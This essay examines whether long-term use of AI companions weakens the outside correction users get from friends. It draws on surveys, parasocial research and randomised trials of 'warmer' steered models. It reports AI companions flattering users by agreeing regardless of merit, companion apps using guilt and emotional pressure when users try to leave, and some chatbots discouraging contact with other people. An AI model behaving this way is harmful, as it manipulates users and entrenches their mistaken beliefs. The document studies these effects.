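# Long-term reliance on AI companions and the loss of outside correction

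## What an outside reference point is and how one could be lost

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots made for this, and many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. One worry is that a person who confides in a companion for months may check their beliefs about themselves, their relationships and the world only with the companion, and stop hearing from the people who would have told them when they were wrong.

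Maya, an invented user, has talked to a companion most evenings for eight months. Her friend Ines did not come to her birthday dinner and posted pictures from another party that night. Maya describes this to the companion and asks whether Ines has wronged her. The companion answers that her hurt makes sense and that a close friend would at least have called. Maya asks nobody else. Tom, who was at the dinner, could have reminded her that Ines had twice asked to move the date because of her sister's engagement party. Maya had read both requests but thought little of them and left them out of her account.

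One respondent to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported never venting to friends about a recurring argument with a boyfriend and writing to ChatGPT instead. The respondent added, "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning."

Relying on someone else for a belief is ordinary and usually sensible. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) describes a layman, B, who believes something because B has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are evidence that A knows the subject, not evidence for the belief itself. Hardwig holds that B's belief can be rational even if B cannot carry out A's inquiry, judge A's evidence or even follow it, since nobody has the time or the talent to look into everything. Epistemic dependence is relying on another source for a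 belief without being able to check that source oneself.

Hardwig attaches conditions to this that Maya's case does not easily meet. B needs good reasons to think that A has made the inquiry, and the chain of appeals has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Expertise is not always necessary. Hardwig's example is a service station attendant, a non-expert, who checks the oil in a car and reports that it is fine. Tom is in the attendant's position. The companion has only Maya's description, so when Maya takes its word about Ines, the chain runs from Maya to the companion and back to Maya. The companion can still add something, such as a general sense of why people miss dinners, and it might ask whether Ines had said anything beforehand. But the two requests will not come up unless it asks and Maya answers.

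On Hardwig's account, a layman can check an expert only through other people. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other physicians about the local cardiologists, but the patient is then relying on those physicians too. An expert's peers can also detect bias and bad faith more easily than the layman can. Dependence on any one source is tolerable because there are other sources.

An outside reference point is a person or source that the user can check a belief against, and whose information and judgment do not come from the companion or from the user's own account. Tom is one, and so is the message thread in which Ines asked to move the date. Ines is also one, and probably the best informed, although she has an interest in the answer. Maya's mother is only partly one, because she forms her own judgment but was not at the dinner and has heard only Maya's version of it.

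Losing an outside reference point is different from being lonely or emotionally dependent on a companion. A lonely person may have a sister who contradicts them every week, while someone who lives with a large family may take every serious question to a chatbot. Emotional dependence means needing the companion in order to feel well, and one sign of it is distress when access ends. In the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". Some of them may still discuss their decisions with a friend before acting, and a user who would not miss the chatbot could accept its judgment on every quarrel.

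In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen describes two related ideas. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when people get their news from friends they chose for other reasons. An echo chamber discredits outside voices, so its members distrust what they hear from non-members. Exposure to missing evidence can burst a bubble, but inside an echo chamber it may only strengthen members' belief that outsiders are hostile.

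Maya, as described, is in something like a bubble of one. She has nothing against Tom, and a single remark from him would probably correct her view. If she came to believe over the months that her friends had never understood her, and the companion agreed, she would take the same remark as further proof, and her position would resemble an echo chamber. The survey found faint signs of both conditions. It reports that 39% of companion users agreed that AI understands them better than most people do, and 6% said their chatbot at times discourages them from talking with others.

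Still, the concepts differ. Nguyen describes networks and communities, whereas a person can lack an outside reference point on one subject and have plenty on another. For example, a network can cover politics and the news very well but include nobody who could tell Maya about the two requests.

The number of people who could lose an outside reference point depends on what counts as companion use. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. In the Center's tables from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives 4% for companionship, and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows the higher rate of emotional support use among young adults.

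The Elon figure is much larger, at 27% of adult internet users. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 such adults in May 2026 to find a sample of 1,000 companion users. The survey defined these users broadly, as anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of them had used AI to entertain themselves, while 38% had sought advice on personal matters such as relationships. That 38% is about 10% of adult internet users, which roughly agrees with the other survey.

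In the Elon group, 53% said they ask AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Yet 59% would generally rather talk with friends and family, while 11% preferred AI. None of these figures measures how many people ask only a companion.

### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the worry has four premises.

1. Other people correct a person's false or distorted beliefs.
2. Long companionship reduces contact with those people, or leads the user to consult them less.
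3. The companion does not supply the correction that those people would have given.
4. The user cannot easily notice the loss.

From these it should follow that long-term users hold more false beliefs, and hold them longer, than they would have done without the companion.

Correction here means information or disagreement that moves a person away from a false or distorted belief. Disagreement alone does not qualify, nor does talking someone out of a true belief. The premise about contact and consultation covers two possibilities. Technology may replace time spent with other people, which researchers call social displacement. Or a person may spend as much time with others as before but take their questions to the companion instead. Maya, for example, could have lunch with Tom every week and never mention Ines. The premise about the companion depends largely on sycophancy, a model's tendency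 to agree with the user whether or not agreement is warranted.

On this argument, the loss would last because people would not notice it. Someone who realised that they no longer heard objections could ring a friend. Some users do notice something, since 35% of the Elon group said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much.

The argument depends on the claim that other people correct us. If they do not, losing them would deprive a user of comfort and company but would not make the user's beliefs less accurate. This premise has the most indirect evidence of any in the argument, even though it seems obvious, and the case for it starts with arithmetic.

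### Why a second opinion has to be independent

Suppose that Maya puts a yes-or-no question to three advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time, and goes with the majority. (The 70% is for illustration; it is not a measurement of anybody's friends.) If the three err independently of one another, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

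So the majority is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single adviser. Suppose instead that two of the advisers repeat whatever the third says. Then all three are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than one adviser alone.

Copies also do some harm, because they can make people overconfident. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all agree 37% of the time (34.3% all right, 2.7% all wrong). When they agree, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343 / 0.370). Three copies always agree, but they are right only 70% of the time. Someone who mistakes copies for independent advisers will therefore feel 93% sure of things that are 70% likely.

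Nguyen makes the same point with Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows more certain with each copy. A user who asks the same companion about the same quarrel three evenings in a row is doing much the same. In Nguyen's subtler case, a man who believes in the Paleo diet gathers a group of people he trusts because they believe in it too. They may all have reached their view separately, but he chose them for it, so their agreement should count for little. Nguyen concedes that copied agreement can sometimes be evidence. Most scientists who accept that the climate is changing have taken it from specialists, but they had good reasons for trusting those specialists, so their agreement carries some weight.

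Following the majority of several independent advisers helps only if the advisers are right more often than not. If each of three independent advisers is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), which is worse than asking one of them. The arithmetic therefore supports the premise about correction only where the people around a user are fairly reliable on the question and their mistakes differ.

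### What surveys of confidants show

Sociologists have tried to measure whether people have several advisers to lose. Their main instrument is a question in the General Social Survey, a long-running face-to-face survey of US adults. The interviewer remarks that most people discuss important matters with others from time to time, then asks for the first names or initials of the people the respondent has done this with in the last six months. If the respondent gives fewer than five names, the interviewer asks, "Anyone else?" Sociologists call this kind of question a name generator. Further questions establish who the named people are and whether they know one another.

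McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006), in *Social Isolation in America*, compared the answers from 1985 with those from 2004 and found that the average number of confidants fell from 2.94 to 2.08. The share of respondents who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%, and the share who named at least one person outside the family fell from 80.1% to 57.2%. The share whose only confidant was a spouse rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. If these figures were right, about a quarter of Americans had no confidant to correct them well before chatbots could have taken that role.

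They were probably wrong. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, published in 2009, the sociologist Claude Fischer pointed out that answers to other questions suggested much less isolation. In 2002, the same survey had asked people how many friends and relatives, excluding colleagues and family at home, they felt close enough to discuss personal or important problems with, and only 5% had none. Of the 2004 respondents who named no confidant, 80% said elsewhere in the interview that they kept in contact with at least three people. Some of the most sociable respondents also appeared isolated. Among members of four or more types of organisation, 14.9% named nobody in 2004, compared with under 3% in 1987. Fischer's inquiries led the survey organisation to find 41 miscoded interviews, but correcting them only moved the estimates of isolation to 8% in 1985 and 23% in 2004. Fischer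 concluded that the rest of the increase was almost surely an artifact too.

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears replied in *Models and Marginals* that any plausible modelling of the data still shows networks shrinking. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin looked for the source of the error and found that the number of names depended significantly on who did the interviewing (abstract reproduced in Lewis, 2013, *Buddy system*).

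In *Important Matters in Political Context*, Lee and Bearman (2017) doubted that interviewers explained much of the 2004 drop and proposed that the survey's timing did. Unlike its predecessors, the 2004 survey was conducted during the autumn of a presidential election. The number of names respondents gave fell sharply around the first televised debate, which suggests that they had begun to interpret "important matters" as "politics", a subject that people discuss with fewer others. If they are right, the survey does not show that Americans had become more isolated in general. This is the most specific explanation of the drop, and the 2004 figures are a poor baseline for any claim about AI companions.

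Newer figures are less alarming than the 2004 result but not entirely reassuring. Pew Research Center found that 81% of US adults have at least one close friend outside the family and 18% have none. Fischer's paper gives earlier figures, with 5% reporting no close friends in 1986 and 9% reporting no good friends in 1998. The three questions were worded differently, so the figures are weak evidence of a steady rise, and the dispute over the 2004 result is another reason for caution.

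KSL's *US men, women and social networks* reports Pew data in which 74% of both men and women would turn to a partner for emotional support, while only 38% of men would turn to a friend. If a man's trouble is with his partner, the person he would normally consult is also the other party to the dispute.

So most people do have someone, but the name generator doesn't measure whether that person ever disagrees with them. McPherson and colleagues warn that it also doesn't measure what people talk about, and Lee and Bearman list some of the topics that respondents in various studies had in mind, from a husband's affair to a fast-food chain changing the colour of its bucket. The question also misses people who matter for correction. Lee and Bearman cite a 2013 study by the sociologist Mario Small, who surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and found that half talked over important matters with people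 who were not important to them. Some of these people were knowledgeable about the subject, and some just happened to be around. A count of close friends would leave out a colleague at the next desk, even though she may correct more of someone's beliefs than a best friend does.

### Friends who flatter

An obvious objection is that friends are not much good at correction. As Nguyen puts it, "Friends make for good parties, but poor information networks". Friends take the user's side and have usually heard only the user's version, and people choose their friends partly for being agreeable.

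Surveys support much of this. McPherson and colleagues found that a person's confidants are much more alike than the general population. In 2004, the education of a respondent's confidants varied less than half as much as education in the population (a standard deviation of 1.48 against 3.17), and their ages varied slightly more than half as much. Confidants also tend to know one another. On a scale where 0 means that two confidants are strangers and 1 means that they are especially close, the average pair scored 0.66. Verasight's *Nearly half say their friends are close with one another* (2026), a small poll of 491 adults, found that 44% agreed that most of their friends are very close to each other. People who talk to each other pass on the same stories, so if three friends heard about the dinner from one another, their advice is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

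Closeness cuts both ways, however. Tom can correct Maya precisely because he knows Ines. A wholly independent stranger would have only Maya's word.

Lee and Bearman observe that people also usually avoid conversations likely to become tense, and raise contentious subjects only with those they feel safe with. Over many conversations, these choices produce the same kind of circle as in the Paleo example.

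In 2002, the psychologist Amanda Rose used the term co-rumination for a habit in which two friends repeatedly go over a problem, speculate about its causes and dwell on how bad it feels. She studied children and adolescents, and found that those who did this more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Her work concerns mood, and it does not show that such friends believe more falsehoods about the person who offended them. But friends who spend an hour rehearsing a grievance are less likely to mention that Ines had asked to move the date. Such a friend acts out of affection, but the effect is roughly the one critics attribute to an AI companion's training.

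Despite this objection, a few partial friends can be worth having if they are partial in different ways, even when a majority vote among them would be useless. Suppose that Maya is in the wrong, and that each of three friends independently has only a 30% chance of telling her so. If she goes with the majority, she will hear the truth 21.6% of the time, which is worse than relying on any one of them. But she could also take a single objection seriously. The chance that at least one friend objects is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, and one objection may be enough to make her reread the messages. If the three were copies who always gave the same answer, the chance would stay at 30%. A lone dissenter is sometimes mistaken, though, and Maya may dismiss the one friend who speaks up.

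The premise that other people correct us holds only for some people, on some subjects. They bring a user facts that the user left out or a judgment that the user would not have reached, and they are more useful when they have not all heard the same account. Direct evidence of how often this happens between friends is thin. The surveys count and describe confidants but don't record corrections, so the premise rests on the arithmetic, on the fact that other people witness things, and on everyday experience. Because only some people provide this correction, the loss of accuracy depends on whom a user stops consulting. It is very small for two flatterers and considerable for Tom.

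### Three hard cases

A housebound man talks to an AI companion all day and sees one friend on Sundays, a blunt woman who has known him for thirty years. One respondent in the Elon survey, who described a very isolated life because of health conditions, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." The man has an outside reference point as long as he tells his friend what he has been thinking, even though he is badly off by most measures. He may be better corrected than a sociable woman whose five confidants all admire her. But if his friend moves away, he has no one else to correct him. He would not be unusual in having only one confidant. Even in 1985, 15% of respondents to the General Social Survey named exactly one.

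An outside reference point can be inaccurate. Suppose a young woman's parents control her money and friendships and tell her that she can't manage alone. Their information and judgment come neither from the companion nor from her own account, so they count as outside reference points under the definition, even though they are the source of the distortion. If her brothers and aunts repeat what her father says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his opinion. If they each formed the same low view of her separately, she is in the situation where a majority is more likely to be wrong than a single adviser. Nguyen notes that some people grow up inside echo chambers, where good intellectual habits can lead them further into error.

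For someone whose family misjudges her, the companion may be the first source to suggest that they are wrong, and spending less time on her parents' opinions could well improve her beliefs. But the companion is a weaker check than it seems, because it relies on her account of events, which her parents have shaped. If she writes that she upset her mother again by being selfish, the conversation starts from the assumption that she was selfish. A teacher or doctor who has seen her manage well can tell her something that neither her parents nor the companion can. The premise that other people correct our mistaken beliefs fails within her household but still holds outside it.

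The last case is a user who doubts the companion's answer and asks a different chatbot. Many people could do this, since 47% of the Elon group regularly use two or more chatbots. On a matter of public fact, such as the side effects of a drug, a second chatbot that looks the answer up gives the user a real check, because the information comes from an outside source. It gives a much weaker check on the matter of Ines, because both chatbots work from Maya's account and may lean the same way if developers have trained both to please users. If their errors were independent, a second chatbot that is right 70% of the time would contradict 70% of the first one's mistakes. If the second instead repeated the first one's mistakes half the time, it would contradict only half of them, and Maya would take its agreement on the rest as confirmation.

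She can improve the check by pasting in the whole message thread instead of her summary, so that the chatbot has the two requests to work from. This matters more than which chatbot she uses. In the Elon survey, one fifth of companion users had used AI to assess whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent. The record of their conversations might help answer that question, but someone who has seen them both before and since they began using AI would know things that no chat log contains.

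## How attachment to a companion forms over weeks and months

Maya had been talking to her companion for eight months when she asked it about Ines. She might have given its answer less weight on the first evening. People often assume that users grow fond of a companion and then begin to believe it. Fondness and belief need separate evidence, and researchers have gathered much more about fondness, starting with work on radio and television.

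### Bonds with people on a screen

In 1956 Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published an essay about the hosts of radio and television programmes. They wrote that the new mass media "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer" (quoted in the class notes *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). A host chats as though to one person and works hard to seem intimate, and the viewer responds as if to an acquaintance. Horton and Wohl named this relationship para-social, and called the intimacy an illusion because the viewer feels close to a host who has never heard of them. Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, a German account of the theory, treats this lack of reciprocity as the decisive difference between para-social relationships and ordinary social life.

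Horton and Wohl's essay drew on observation, not experiment, according to the reference entry *parasocial interaction*. They thought most people add bonds with media figures to their ordinary social lives, while a few use them as a substitute. In 1989 Perse and Rubin disputed this and found that the bonds arise naturally from time spent with media figures.

Researchers later separated two things that the essay had treated as one. A parasocial interaction takes place during the programme, as when a viewer answers the newsreader's "good evening", while a parasocial relationship continues afterwards, as when the viewer wonders during the day how the newsreader is getting on. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020 and found that researchers still often blur the two.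 The most popular questionnaire, used in 86 of the studies, does not distinguish them well, so some findings about lasting relationships may actually describe viewers' responses during a programme.

Watching the same people every week does not always strengthen a viewer's bond with them. For *A Longitudinal Study on the Effects of Parasocial Relationships and Breakups*, Siegenthaler, Aegerter and Fahr (2021) had overweight adults in Germany watch one shortened episode of the weight-loss contest *The Biggest Loser* a week for five weeks. They edited the episodes so that one man and one woman filled 52% of the screen time in the first four, and then both left the show. The viewers' bonds with these two contestants did not grow. Stronger bonds did not lead viewers to exercise more or to feel more capable of exercising, and distress at the departure made no difference to either.

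Only 149 of the 603 people who began the study remained in the analysis. It was also a weak test of what a favourite programme can do, because participants spent just half an hour a week with two strangers a researcher had picked. Still, the result counts against the idea that exposure alone is enough. Siegenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which viewers who lost a media figure felt distress, though less than after an ordinary breakup, and viewers with stronger bonds felt more distress. Schramm and colleagues identify long-term effects of any kind as one of the main gaps in the research.

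There is even less evidence that viewers come to trust what a media figure says. The reference entry describes someone who believes a familiar news anchor over a stranger, but as an illustration, not a finding. Believing the anchor may also be reasonable, since anchors, unlike most strangers, work with a newsroom.

In a 2011 experiment, Lauricella, Gola and Calvert had 21-month-olds learn to nest cups by size from either Elmo, a character American children know well, or DoDo, one they mostly don't. The children learned better from Elmo. In later work, children learned more from DoDo after playing with a DoDo toy, especially if they had nurtured it. A bond with a character can therefore help a child learn from it. But the characters nested the cups correctly, and the children had no reason to doubt them, so the experiments don't show whether affection would make anyone accept a mistake.

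### When the figure answers

Unlike a television host, an AI companion can ask a user how a dinner went, and a week later it may bring up by name someone the user mentioned. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes three features that make such a relationship feel mutual. The replies depend on what the user has just written, stored memories give the two a shared history, and a consistent persona gives the user someone in particular to talk to, none of which requires the system to have feelings.

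De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, compares companions with other things people become attached to, including celebrities, pets and treasured objects. Companions respond, seem to understand, are always available, validate the user's feelings and seldom criticise or reject the user, while the others have these features only in part. A companion that rarely criticises will also rarely tell Maya that she has been unfair to Ines. The qualities that encourage attachment may therefore make companions poor at correction, although some people manage to be both kind and frank.

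Scholars disagree about whether "parasocial" still describes attachment to an AI companion. Those who keep the term argue, as Namvarpour and colleagues report, that the system has no human experience or agency of its own, so the intimacy is still one-sided. Others reply that a companion that answers, remembers and changes the course of a conversation is very different from a media figure who can't respond. The article *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media* distinguishes parasocial relationships from romances or mentorships by their one-sidedness. By that definition, whether the term fits depends on whether a generated reply counts as giving something back.

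Another difference matters more for correction. A newsreader reads the same bulletin to everyone, whatever they believe, so even an infatuated viewer hears things that did not start with her. A companion bases its replies on what Maya has told it. It is more like a friend than the newsreader is, but it may give her less outside information about Ines. "Attachment" is a more useful word here because it describes the user's side of the bond without making a claim about the companion's.

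### Replika, Mitsuku and the 2023 update

Early research on companion apps relied on people who already liked them. For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of Replika, an app marketed as an AI friend. The users said they started out of curiosity and kept the talk superficial, then confided more as they came to trust the app. In a follow-up, the researchers tracked 25 users over twelve weeks. Interviews like these can show how a bond develops in people who form one, but they leave out people who quit the app soon after trying it.

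Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis instead asked 118 people to chat with Mitsuku, an older chatbot that worked from hand-written rules, seven times over three weeks. The participants felt less close to it with each session. They had not chosen Mitsuku and the novelty wore off, much as the German viewers never warmed to contestants researchers had chosen for them. Neither result is much evidence about present-day companions with a good memory and a persona the user has picked.

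A more recent experiment suggests that experienced users can quickly transfer their expectations to a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions chat once a week for four weeks with a generic program called Study Bot. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of it began to move closer to their views of those companions. This may help explain how someone can move from one app to another without starting from nothing, but the experiment can't show how a first attachment forms.

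The strength of some attachments became clear in 2023, when Replika's maker removed a feature for erotic roleplay. De Freitas and three colleagues compared Reddit posts by Replika users from before and after the change, and did the same for OpenAI's later move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. According to De Freitas's summary, both changes angered users, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language that indicated poor mental health, and more often wrote that the companion's personality was gone. In a survey from the same project, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and expected to mourn only a pet more. They also felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship, even those with acquaintances and strangers.

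People who post about an app on Reddit are presumably among its keenest users, and they may not grieve as much as they expect to. Given the contrast with ChatGPT, the Replika findings may also overstate how attached people become to general assistants.

### A randomised trial of warmth

Interviews and forum posts cannot separate a companion's effects on people from differences in who seeks one out. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by randomly assigning 3,534 UK adults to warmer or colder versions of the same model.

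The warmth came from a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer. If *h* stands for the activations there and *v* for the vector, the model carries on from

*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. With λ at zero the model behaves as usual, a positive λ makes it seek a relationship with the user, and a negative λ makes it avoid one. To find *v*, the researchers took about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely relative to its partner, and subtracting it did the opposite. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights anyone can download. Relationship-seeking covered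 humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

The researchers steered the model instead of using a simpler written instruction such as "be warm", because participants can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of manner midway through a conversation, the steered model's behaviour moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models that worked from instructions.

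The vector also made the model more sycophantic, which matters a good deal for correction. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but the warmer versions probably still agreed with people more. Any effect of warmth in the results may therefore be partly an effect of agreement.

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. Each person was randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Most of the results below compare the positive doses with the negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

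#### Liking and wanting

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell about as fast as ratings of the others rose. Anyone who trained a model on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people continue to enjoy relationship-seeking behavior.

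Attachment grew over the weeks. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. Across all conditions, it rose by 1.92 points a week, and faster at higher doses. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the AI, and this decline was also faster at higher doses.

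Most of the rise in sadness, however, came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some of it may have been regret at the end of a study that 93.2% of them said they had enjoyed. Participants were also given the option of saying goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. That comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Overall, people who used the relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to say goodbye than those who used the relationship-avoiding ones.

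Liking, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth level of around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues liken this to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They also had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 release scored about λ = 0.28, and scores were trending upward. Ordinary chatbots at that time were therefore closer to the level that produced the most attachment than to the level people found off-putting, and newer models may be closer still.

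To see whether liking and wanting came apart in individuals, the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and sadness at parting had risen or fallen over the month. The shares were these:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% whose liking fell while their sadness rose show what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency formation. This figure covers the whole sample, including people who spent the month discussing UK policy with a cold AI, so it doesn't measure how many people became dependent because of the AI's warmth. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person showed this pattern, or about 4 in 100. The difference was larger between people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking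 AI and those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, at one additional person in every 11, or about 9 in 100.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The classification uses only the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly is classified the same way as someone with a serious problem. "Wanting" here means feeling sad that the week's conversations had ended, which is milder than being unable to stop. But warmth also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, while a single session had no such effect a month later.

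#### Wellbeing

Using relationship-seeking AI for a month had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. The difference from relationship-avoiding AI was 0.00 standard deviations on a scale combining depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and 0.04 on one for loneliness and social connection, well within what chance could produce. People did feel a little better straight after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect shrank over the month.

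Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The policy group had improved relative to people who had only one session, while the personal group had not. Personal conversations may therefore have done no harm and only taken the place of more useful ones, but this explanation compares two studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

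#### Beliefs about consciousness

The trials also found a change in what people believe, which is rare in this literature. After a month with relationship-seeking AI, participants rated AI assistants 11.01 points higher on how conscious they seem. On questions about whether AI really is conscious, feels emotions or is aware of itself, they scored 4.93 points higher than participants who had relationship-avoiding AI. Most still thought AI is not conscious. But the questions were about AI in general, so people had generalized from one AI to the whole technology.

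A single session produced no detectable difference in these beliefs, but participants answered about a month later, so a brief effect could have faded by then. In the longer trial, random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, so there is strong evidence that they came to differ. However, the researchers asked about consciousness only at the end, so it is unclear how much the warm versions raised the belief and how much the cold ones lowered it.

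### Ordinary chatbots and teenage users

Kirk and colleagues used a modified model and short sessions, while Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues studied commercial products in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025). In July and August 2024, Chandra's team asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for five weeks using ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional matters. Another 60 people used the internet and AI as usual.

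Over five weeks, ratings of attachment to the chatbot rose by 60.77% in the first group and by 27.78% in the second. The difference of 32.99 percentage points compares rises in ratings on a five-point scale, not numbers of people, and its margin of error runs from about 2 points to 64. By the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached, though the average answer was still on the side of disagreement. The researchers found no difference between the groups on a separate scale of dependence, which covers over-reliance, withdrawal and loss of control.

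One participant explained their attachment by saying that ChatGPT knew things about them that even close friends did not. When they felt guilty, the participant said, ChatGPT "reminded me I'm just human". That may have been the right thing to say, but it would have been comforting even if the guilt was deserved.

The participants who already used AI often became less attached than the newcomers did, which fits other studies' finding that the novelty fades. But they also reported a larger increase in withdrawal, the discomfort of going without AI, so a person may find a chatbot less appealing over time and still miss it.

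Teenagers might respond differently, but the evidence on them is weaker. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 extracts from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, and nobody checked the writers' ages. The search also favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress or damage to everyday life, so the collection can help identify problems but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

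Some of the writers had given up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. One reported a panic attack after finding the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot was not real. Knowing this does not seem to stop people from feeling that they owe a companion something. Some apps encourage the feeling. De Freitas describes an audit in which all five companion platforms examined used emotional pressure, including appeals to guilt, when users tried to leave.

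A few posts are about belief as well as feeling. One writer sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Another thought that the characters they often played were changing how they saw their own personality. A third, who had found it awkward to explore their gender with other people, tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and concluded that their assigned gender did not fit. The companion may have helped this writer reach a true belief that the people around them had made hard to reach. The writer with muddled memories most needs someone who was there and can confirm what happened.

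### From attachment to authority

Users can miss a companion without deferring to it, so evidence of attachment does not show that the companion has authority over them. To link attachment to authority, a study would have to find that attached users accept the companion's judgment more readily than they otherwise would.

Most of the results above concern only affection. Mourning a changed Replika, saying goodbye to a model and feeling sad on a Friday show how much people care about a companion, not how far they believe it. Confiding in a companion gives it more of the user's own account to work from, but gives the user no more reason to accept its replies. The trial by Kirk and colleagues even provides some evidence that affection doesn't bring authority, since participants found the relationship-seeking versions more likeable but no more helpful.

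The closest measure is what Kirk and colleagues call reliance, which combines wanting to talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions with having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Relationship-seeking AI raised reliance by 2.71 points, less than half its effect on separation distress. The topic of conversation made a larger difference. In the first week, reliance was 7.21 points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.06 points. This is the best sign so far that people rely more on a companion as the weeks pass. But someone who talks about a troubled marriage gets more advice they can act on than someone who debates UK policy, so part of the gap may come from opportunity rather than trust. The measure also doesn't cover whether the advice was good or whether the person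 had asked anyone else.

Chandra and colleagues asked more directly whether people relied on AI for decisions and advice on important parts of their lives. About 35% of those who had used it for emotional matters agreed, against 27% of the others, but the difference between the groups' ratings could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a shift in beliefs about consciousness is stronger, but the shift has two possible explanations. Participants may have deferred to the AI's claims, since the relationship-seeking versions simulated emotion and claimed to have experiences. Or they may have judged for themselves after a month of lifelike conversation, as someone might come to think a dog is smarter after living with it.

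A better test would randomly assign users to conditions that make some more attached than others, have the companion give all of them the same mistaken advice, and compare how many in each group follow it. Kirk and colleagues collected data that come fairly close to this. Every week, their participants discussed moral dilemmas with the AI and talked with it about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have kept those results for a separate paper. The results could show whether the AI's influence grew over the month and whether the warmer versions influenced participants more.

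## Whether companions reduce contact with other people

A companion's influence over Maya would matter less if she still saw Tom every week and told him what was on her mind. Whether she would tell him is a separate question from whether she would still see him. Researchers have fairly often tested the simpler half of the premise, that long-term users see less of other people.

Under the social displacement hypothesis, a companion could reduce contact with other people in three ways. It takes up time that a person could have spent with others. Talking to it may also make them want company less, so that they call nobody even when they have time. And it can remove a reason for contact. Someone who asks the companion how to fix a tap has no need to phone an uncle, and so misses whatever else the uncle would have said. Only the loss of time depends directly on how many hours a person spends with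 the companion.

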